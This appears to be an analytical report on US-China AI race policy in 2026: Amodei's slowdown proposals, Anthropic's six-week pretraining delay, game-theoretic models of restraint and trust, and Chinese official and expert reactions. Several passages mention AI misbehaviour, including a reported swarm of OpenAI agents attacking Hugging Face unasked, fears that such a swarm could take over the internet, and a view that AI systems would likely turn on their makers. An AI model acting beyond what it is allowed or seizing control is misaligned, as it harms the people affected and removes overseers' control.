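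In AI 2027, the slowdown does not reassure China, which builds its own superintelligence. But the Chinese system is weaker and has less computing power, so the United States, having first used its lead to work on safety, can then use it to strike a favourable deal. AI 2027 says that the scenario is not a recommendation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that so short a delay, only a few months, would probably not solve the safety problem.

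Amodei has applied the argument to real countries since at least February 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, a Spanish report on his ChinaTalk interview, describes a plan for the United States to keep a two-year lead over China through export controls and use some of that time to put safeguards in place. Amodei feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would keep either from pushing the technology forward.

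By September 2026, Amodei wanted restraint to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. Recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at coordination with China.

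Amodei also holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies have over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. The rest of his plan is meant to enlarge that lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he wants tighter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against smuggling and model theft, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also backs measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

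Amodei hopes slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In November he wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If China continued at full speed, it would catch up once the United States had fallen six to 12 months behind its original schedule, which is less than he wants. If the United States moved at half speed and China at three-quarters speed, the lead would last 24 to 48 months. The United States would then be 12 to 24 months behind schedule, which matches his year or two but uses up the whole lead. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, whether because it has less to copy, has fewer chips or agrees to.

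Other writers think the United States has more room for restraint. ChinaTalk concludes from its study of Chinese dependence that the United States might not need an agreement with Beijing to regulate AI. Astral Codex Ten compares the cost of safety measures with a tenfold advantage in compute and calls the effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that slowing down need not end Western dominance because China is too far behind. None of these arguments requires China to trust the United States.

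### What Anthropic has spent so far

Anthropic's policy has included a similar condition since February 2026, tying any pause in development to a significant lead over competitors. Because that lead is Anthropic's rather than the United States', another American company could erase it as easily as a Chinese one.

In November Anthropic slowed down anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued,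 which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

He called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but between 12 and 23% of his estimate of the American lead over China. The country gives up even less if other American developers carry on, as they did. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's essay by proposing flexible limits on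 how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic has therefore shown that a company can give up part of its own lead, but this is weak evidence about what would happen to the United States if its whole industry slowed down.

### Who gains from a slower race

Critics see a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and raised $81.3 billion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei proposes would keep out new competitors because only established companies could meet them. It also objects that the evaluators aren't independent enough, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

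The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the related point that requiring a certificate for each new level of capability locks in the companies' ranking at the moment a government adopts the system. But it also identifies a weakness in the theory that Anthropic has captured its regulators: the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

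Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because nobody outside saw the original date. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus as a risk that might cost investors money. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new models ten days before the share sale, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but it doesn't prove that they liked it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

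A company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country, so a commercial motive doesn't refute the argument for using the lead to slow down. It does more to weaken the argument that restraint will influence China. A developer with no interest in safety might also choose a slowdown that protects its market position, so an observer in Beijing can learn very little from it.

### The objection that China would not stop

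President Trump rejected the first essay within days. According to Kumari, he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter." House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to a moratorium for the same reason. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took Trump's side.

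The officials and Amodei disagree about less than this suggests. Amodei expects China to keep going, says he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and opposes a moratorium himself. They disagree about whether a state should keep its entire lead or may give up some of it. The officials reason that every month of its lead that the United States gives up makes defeat a little more likely, and that defeat would be so terrible that no gain in safety could make up for it.

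That conclusion also assumes that American AI poses little danger to Americans. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has some room for caution even if the winner takes everything, and it should use that room unless it sees no danger in its own systems. Trump's case therefore depends more on the word "hoax" than on his remark about winning, which Amodei could accept.

The officials have a stronger case when they say the lead is uncertain, because the United States could lose first place to China if it planned a slowdown around a longer lead than it has. The administration has also accepted some of what Amodei asked for. In his second essay, he welcomes a White House accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, neither of which slows AI development.

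Some people who share the fear of losing to China conclude that the United States should seek an agreement with it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a safer path, analysts tell a future president that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone. He also sees that racing is getting out of control, so he offers China a joint system of regulation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

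Waiting for an agreement protects the United States from exploitation, but it lets Beijing decide whether American AI becomes safer. Amodei tries to avoid this by arguing that democracies can slow down on their own as far as their lead allows, and need China's agreement only to slow down more. Kumari reports that Amodei wants such agreements to be either strongly verifiable or so limited that a cheater would not gain a decisive military advantage. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of development would be the hardest to achieve, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

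### Moving first so that China follows

Few people seem to make the second argument explicitly. Kokotajlo comes closest. He helped write Plan A, which proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China, but by July 2026 he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He compares the agreement he wants to nuclear non-proliferation, in which he thinks a leading power restrained itself to get a deal.

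As Rodriguez and Cox present it, Kokotajlo's argument starts from Chinese companies' reliance on following closely behind American ones. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, even before Beijing agreed to anything. The leading state would also benefit from restraint even if no other state followed. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions, whereas a nuclear weapon is very unlikely to explode in its owner's possession. A president might also be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons would not make possible.

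Finally, the argument is that China could join without trusting anyone. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even so, the group sees only a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

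One domestic rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. If they now use half for research, as Gan assumes, the rule would cut research computing by a factor of 2.5. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would set American companies back by about 4.3 months. A seven-month lead could absorb that delay, but a three-month lead could not unless Chinese companies were also delayed.

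Drafting mostly explains why the United States would lose little by going first, so going first would reveal little about its intentions. Other parts of Plan A would be much more convincing evidence of those intentions. Companies would publish how they train their models, other countries would be able to catch up with the frontier, and the parties would destroy data centres built after the agreement if it collapsed. A state that wanted to dominate its rival would be very reluctant to do any of these things. But these steps are part of the agreement, so China would not see them until after it had decided to negotiate.

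American restraint might also influence China without reassuring it. The New Indian Express points out that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing against a paused leader when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. American developers have the most capable systems, so they usually encounter new dangers first. If they slowed down to their own real disadvantage, Chinese officials might conclude that the danger was greater than they had thought. They could conclude this even if they thought the United States was hostile, since a hostile state also fears losing control of its AI.

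For restraint from strength to work, Beijing would have to believe that American companies were afraid and not merely protecting their profits, so the commercial objections matter abroad as well as at home. Detailed evidence from accidents would help, because Chinese researchers could check it for themselves. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

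### Whether a smaller lead makes a deal easier

A month after Amodei's 2025 interview, the academics Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that he had the effect of parity backwards. They doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the starting line, should run, but if both are at the starting line, they should call off the race if they can.

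Suppose, using invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to each state, defeat is worth nothing, and a truce is worth 60, because both would still gain from peaceful uses of AI. A state should race only if its chance of winning is above 60%, so both will accept a truce only if neither is above that threshold. A leader with an 80% chance will prefer to race, even though it could stop more safely than its rival. It will prefer a truce if the race is dangerous enough. For example, a 30% chance that racing ends in a disaster worth nothing to either side would lower the leader's expected value from racing from 80 to 56, which is less than the truce is worth.

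Roussel and colleagues' formulas show the same effect and a drawback. The table shows how much harm a disaster would have to cause for each state to pause, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Leader pauses although the laggard races | Laggard joins a leader that has paused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% | Any cost | 3.9 |

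If the United States and China are equally advanced in AI, they can sustain a joint pause with only a moderate fear of disaster, but neither will readily pause alone. With a wide lead, the United States would readily pause first, but China would need a much stronger fear of disaster to follow.

Amodei disagrees with Goldstein and Salib mainly about whether an agreement is possible. If China and the United States can't make one that both trust, being equally advanced leaves them stuck in the race Amodei fears. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states cut safety drastically when they learn the race is close. Goldstein and Salib think inspectors could verify an agreement, because the most powerful systems need large, conspicuous facilities. They also proposed a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, so that both countries would get the best systems at the same time.

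They accept that their argument changes if the race has "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. That could happen once AI speeds up economic growth or its own development. A state that is winning then has good reason to race harder, while two states that are nearly level gain least from another step. In Harris and Vickers's patent race, nearly level rivals gained most from another step, because the first to finish took the prize however small the margin. Parity is therefore a reason to race if a narrow lead at the end would decide everything, but the case for a truce is much stronger if a country needs a wide lead to dominate its rival.

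### Whether restraint can reassure alongside chip controls

Under Amodei's plan, the United States would slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In his second essay he again wants talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the essay supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

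Combining restraint with tighter controls on China's access to computing power makes sense under the first argument, because the controls protect the lead that gives the United States room to work on safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had described the task for democracies as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". But the same controls remove most of what might have reassured Beijing. Suppose the United States runs at half speed for a year while China runs at three quarters. The American lead shrinks by three months. If tighter controls also halve China's computing power, they set it back by about 3.25 months, so the United States ends the year slightly further ahead than it began. The United States has still given up six months of progress, which matters to anyone worried about accidents, but a government worried about domination would see no concession because the American lead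 has not shrunk.

In the earlier worked example, restraint by a leader with a comfortable margin raised the rival's trust from 0.30 to 0.39. If a hostile leader likes the combined policy almost as much as a trustworthy one does, and adopts it with probability 0.55 compared with the trustworthy leader's 0.6, trust rises only to 0.32. If a trustworthy leader would hesitate to tighten the controls, and so adopts the policy with probability 0.4 while the hostile leader's probability stays at 0.55, trust falls to 0.24.

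There may be worse effects than distrust. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. He writes that a large American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Pacing would keep that window open longer, while chip controls would make it harder for China to use the extra time for anything other than such action.

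The way Americans talk about China could also make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci thinks Amodei's arguments for controls may be sound, but that Amodei gives up political room for manoeuvre by putting them first. Falcucci cites a study which found that the public is less willing to cooperate with an adversary against a common threat after hearing the adversary described negatively. That reluctance would make an agreement harder for an American president to defend at home.

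Controls might still help to get an agreement if Washington used them to bargain. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead partly to increase the country's leverage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The article's subtitle proposes trading throttling for pacing. This fits Salib and Goldstein's 2025 argument for a truce between equals, because a truce that freezes an American lead offers China much less.

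Suppose, with invented numbers again, that permanent second place under an agreement is worth 30 to China. If China refuses, it has a 20% chance of catching up, which is worth 100, and an 80% chance of an outcome worth 15. Refusing is worth 32 on average, so China refuses. If American throttling would cut its chance of catching up to 10%, refusing is worth only 23.5, and China should accept. The United States could also get China to accept without a threat by making the agreement worth more than 32, for instance by letting China catch up while the agreement lasts, as Plan A would.

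Pressure may get China to sign an agreement, but it would not make China trust the United States. A government that signs under pressure has strong reason to cheat, or to leave once it is stronger. A threat also works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Controls that Washington means to keep whatever Beijing does, as Amodei proposes, give China no incentive to restrain its AI development. To use them as leverage, Washington would have to offer to ease them in return for verified restraint.

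Rented computing power would be safer for the United States to offer than chips. Washington could restore access for a few months at a time and withdraw it if inspectors found a breach, but it can't take back chips that China already has. Beijing might not concede much in return for access that Washington could withdraw.

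## How China reads American proposals to slow down

Amodei's September essay asked American companies to slow down and Washington to tighten its controls on China, so Chinese commentators were responding to both requests. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the essay mentions China 12 times. The best-known replies appeared between 13 and 16 September and came from people of very different standing. Ministers and ministry spokespeople speak for the Chinese government, while analysts quoted in state newspapers do not, although editors are unlikely to print explanations that the authorities dislike.

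### What the ministries said

On 14 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the essay. He replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He called for all parties to cooperate but took no position on whether AI development should slow down.

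Guo's answer was partly stock language. In July another foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, used almost the same formula to respond to a White House accusation that Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model. Beijing Youth Daily's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026) quotes him as saying that politicising technology and trade would only interfere with AI development and served nobody's interests. Guo's use of the formula is therefore weak evidence of what the ministry thought about slowing down.

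The commerce ministry may not have replied to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. But the Global Times report that Stan cites dates the ministry's statement to some days before the essay, when the ministry was answering American complaints about distillation. Three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. The ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry was therefore already attributing American actions to a pursuit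 of monopoly before Amodei proposed a slowdown.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, outranks both spokespeople. His essay on AI risks appeared on 13 September, one day after Amodei's, and he may have written it before Amodei's came out. He complained that "certain nations" use their lead in AI against others, but he also described a danger that Amodei would recognise. He wrote that some nations and organisations can now "rapidly discover vulnerabilities at scale" and carry out complex hacking, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He wanted China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage such risks.

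If Chen is mainly afraid of what American models can do, an American slowdown would give his ministry more time to prepare. Beijing could welcome that even if it distrusted the motive.

### The "Cold War playbook"

The state-run Global Times published its editorial on 13 September, and Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese text under the headline *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Aiming at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The editorial opens by comparing Amodei's appeal to "anti-involution", a Chinese term for efforts to stop companies from ruining each other through excessive competition, then dismisses the resemblance as a disguise.

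The Global Times editors objected mainly to the order of Amodei's steps. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the editorial said the United States would first choke China's supply of technology to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions attached. Moscow objected similarly to the sequence of the Baruch Plan. The editors linked Amodei's proposal to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that excludes China.

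The editors understood that the United States would slow down too, since they explained the controls as a way to stop China from overtaking it during the slowdown. They gave Amodei no credit for this, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on combining a slowdown with chip controls.

The Global Times editors acknowledged that AI is dangerous and listed loss of control among the problems facing all of humanity. But they thought nobody could make AI safer worldwide while containing China, one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI. *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their argument that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. This argument could be right even if Amodei is sincere. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, made a calmer version of it to NPR when she asked what cooperation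 on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

Global Times is often harsher than Chinese diplomats, so its editorial isn't a statement of policy. But Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, reposted it, which suggests that the authorities found the argument acceptable.

### A leader afraid of being caught

Global Times also quoted six experts in two news reports, and they did not all attribute the same motive to the Americans.

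| Expert | Position | Explanation of the call to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms industry analyst | A leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down |
| Li Yong | Researcher at a trade association | A face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge |
| Zhou Mi | Researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry | Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others |
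| Xiang Ligang | Telecoms and technology policy analyst | Amodei wants China's cooperation and also wants to hold China back |
| Liu Shaoshan | Robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei | Describing AI as decisive for national security raises the value of AI companies |
| Xiao Qian | AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University | Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open models |

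Churchill thought that a concession from strength would look magnanimous, and Dulles attributed Soviet restraint to Soviet weakness. Ma and Li, by contrast, attributed the September proposal for restraint to the leading side's fear that China would catch up, though they did not claim that China had already won. Ma's explanation assumes that the United States is ahead, because only the leader can gain from slowing both sides to preserve its lead.

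Ma sees the United States as a leader that is losing ground. Yoder thought such a power had less to prove, but Ma is suspicious of its motives. These views are compatible because Yoder was writing about what a declining state does, while Ma was writing about what American companies were asking others to do.

In the earlier worked example, restraint raised the rival's trust to 0.72 when the restrained state lacked a comfortable margin, and to 0.39 when it was a comfortable leader. If the American lead is as fragile as Ma thinks, an actual American slowdown ought to be more convincing than one by a leader that felt safe. Ma avoided this conclusion by predicting, as Qi reports, that "No company will actually slow down", but a slowdown that Chinese observers could verify would contradict him.

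Li's remark also casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that nobody would suspect a leader of slowing down out of necessity. An observer who thinks that American investments in AI have disappointed might suspect that the companies are short of money. Suppose Beijing saw a 0.3 chance that a shortage of money would force the leader to slow down. A trustworthy leader with a comfortable margin would then slow down with probability 0.72 and a hostile one with probability 0.58, so Beijing's trust would rise from 0.3 to only 0.35, instead of 0.39. The effect is small, but leaders as well as laggards can face the suspicion that their restraint is forced.

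Chinese commentators were attributing American behaviour to anxiety well before September. In August, responding to a former American defence official's article about defending against Chinese cyberattacks, Wang Yiwei of Renmin University said the United States was anxious because China had broken the American monopoly in AI (Suo, 2026, *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”，专家：暴露了美方焦虑感，贼喊捉贼*). Three days before Amodei's essay, Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that Washington was panicking as never before (Hu, 2026, *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*). He cited Bessent's warnings, the distillation charges and a CIA official's announcement of wider spying on Chinese technology companies.

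Hu called these reactions a mirror of China's achievements. He thought the two countries needed to communicate, but warned Chinese readers not to imagine that the United States would keep to any rules. Anyone who believes this will give very little weight to an American promise.

Qi's report cited fear of China to explain both American proposals to slow down and American officials' refusal to do so. If the same motive explains both, neither restraint nor acceleration can change a Chinese observer's mind about American aims. Dulles had likewise used one explanation for opposite Soviet moves.

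As with Dulles, the explanation may still be partly correct. Bessent and Amodei had both said openly that they feared a Chinese lead, so the experts had good evidence that Americans were worried about China. They had much less evidence that the fear of AI itself was a pretext, since Amodei could sincerely fear both AI and a Chinese lead.

### When Washington held models back

Chinese commentators had one chance in 2026 to interpret US government actions that came closer to restraint. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. At the end of the month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

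Hu Dingkun (2026) did not accept that safety was the reason the United States restricted foreigners' access to the best models. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, he called the restrictions "America First" applied to AI. He argued that the United States was creating an artificial technology gap and reserving the most advanced tools for itself.

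This was not a slowdown in development. Hu's conclusion about its effect is close to ChinaTalk's view that release delays may widen the real American lead, so even a Chinese observer who isn't especially suspicious could see such delays as competition. The episode suggests that Beijing would look first at whether American laboratories had reduced their research, and that limits on releases would earn the United States little or no trust.

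### The 2023 letter and the Chinese scientists who share the fear

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the best-known earlier appeal, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not mention China or chip controls. Chinese companies had nothing as capable as GPT-4, and Baidu had introduced its first chatbot of this kind only days before. The proposed ceiling would barely have restricted Chinese developers and would have given them half a year to catch up.

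Some in China nevertheless objected to the letter. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that failing to develop would be the greatest danger. Zhang Linghan later used nearly the same words as the title of her analysis of AI policy. Zhou's argument was about China's needs and didn't depend on the motives of the letter's American signatories.

Others were more sympathetic. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and a centre he directs surveyed several hundred people in China about it. Roughly a quarter supported the pause, while about nine in ten wanted safety and governance rules for large models that serve the public. The sample was not representative, but respondents seem to have distinguished regulation from a pause, as Gao Wen did three years later.

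Several of China's most respected computer scientists have gone further. In Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Chinese and Western colleagues proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

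Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, takes the risks seriously too. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, she regretted that relations between China and the United States were worsening just as the science was advancing quickly, because this made it harder for the two countries to manage the dangers together.

These people can offer Beijing an explanation of American restraint other than anxiety about China. If American laboratories slowed down and published what had frightened them, Yao or Zeng could tell officials whether the danger looked real. But neither the red lines nor the 2025 statement asked China to stop by itself, and most of the signatories advise the government or speak to the public without making policy. Their views show that Americans are not alone in fearing AI, but not that the Chinese leadership would act on that fear.

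### Two names for one dialogue

The two governments were already talking about AI while Chinese newspapers were attacking Amodei. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's announcement on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks. This arrangement suits Beijing because the officials who discuss AI safety can raise chip controls in the same talks.

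Trump and Xi then agreed at their summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next high-level exchange would cover both the risks and the benefits of advanced AI (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Reuters, Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that China valued Washington's use of the other term, although the American account said both sides had agreed to it.

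The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports how China described the talks two days later. Amodei would not have described them as a way of "advancing" AI. The difference in names may also matter in practice, because a dialogue about superintelligence implies that both governments expect such systems and need to prepare for them, while a dialogue about AI can just as easily cover trade and access to technology.

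Bessent told an American audience in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again that month in China, he said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

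Neither government announced any limit on the pace of AI development. But in the talks, Beijing agreed to an incident channel twelve days after the American proposal appeared, despite the harsh language about that proposal, which is evidence against reading the September replies too literally. China could gain from such a channel whether or not it trusted the United States, so its consent shows an interest in avoiding accidents but not much about what it thinks of American motives.

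### Silence about Anthropic's delay

Ma's prediction that no company would slow down proved wrong about eleven weeks later, on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Chinese technology site DoNews covered the announcement that evening in *Anthropic推迟下一代模型预训练六周以强化安全对齐* (2026), a short item written by an AI model. The item called the delay preventive, said no accident had caused it, and added that Anthropic would postpone the training again if it had not met its safety standards by January. It did not speculate about Anthropic's motives.

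No prominent Chinese official or expert seems to have responded in the first days after the announcement. A six-week delay at one company may have seemed too minor to discuss, or Chinese officials may not have wanted to disrupt the new dialogue. The news also came with a familiar message about China. World Journal's *放慢AI發展腳步 Anthropic延後最新模型訓練*, a report for Chinese readers in the United States, includes Amodei's statement that authoritarian states must not be allowed to develop AI first.

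A sceptic could cite the same report to doubt that Anthropic had slowed down much. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if six weeks of a year produced no progress, the other 46 would produce about as much as 92 weeks at the old speed.

Washington's actions that month suggested the opposite. On 17 November Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Two days later the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Commerce Department published guidance on 1 December, the day after Anthropic's announcement, telling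 some operators to get permission by 17 February if they wanted to keep serving Chinese customers.

Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the same stage of training by six weeks. If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, it would wait over six months longer between major models. Beijing would have had good reason to conclude that the United States was slowing China down more than itself, even though the delay was a company's decision and the limits were the government's.

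### Restraint without chip controls

Beijing has never seen the American government decide to slow its own AI development without new measures against China. The June restrictions limited access, Amodei's proposal came from a company and included controls, and Trump rejected it within days. Chinese experts may treat companies and the state as one, as Qi's report did, but a company cannot promise that its competitors will also slow down or that Washington will keep the controls unchanged.

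The public replies may also have been bargaining. Trump and Xi were about to meet, and Beijing wanted the chip controls eased. Praising American restraint would have weakened its complaint that the United States was trying to contain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would condemn the proposal with probability 0.9 if it was unpersuaded and 0.7 if it was privately reassured. After hearing the condemnation, an outsider should raise the probability that Beijing was unpersuaded from 0.5 to only 0.56.

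If the US government imposed a slowdown that China could verify, it would answer some of the Chinese objections but not all of them. Xiang's complaint about contradictory aims would have no basis if Washington added no new controls. Xiao's commercial explanation would be harder to defend if Anthropic and its American competitors all lost income under the same rule, and Ma could no longer say that nobody was slowing down. Li could still suspect that disappointing investments had forced the decision, and Hu Xijin could still expect the United States to break its word.

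That tests the arguments, and people who lose one argument often find another. The 2023 letter is weak evidence that the form of a proposal matters. It came without measures against China, a Chinese scientist signed it, and Zhou opposed it because he thought China needed to develop and did not attribute it to American fear. But China was much further behind then. As it catches up, Chinese observers have more reason to suspect that the leading state wants to stop the race while it is still ahead, and the United States would have to give up more of its lead to persuade them otherwise.
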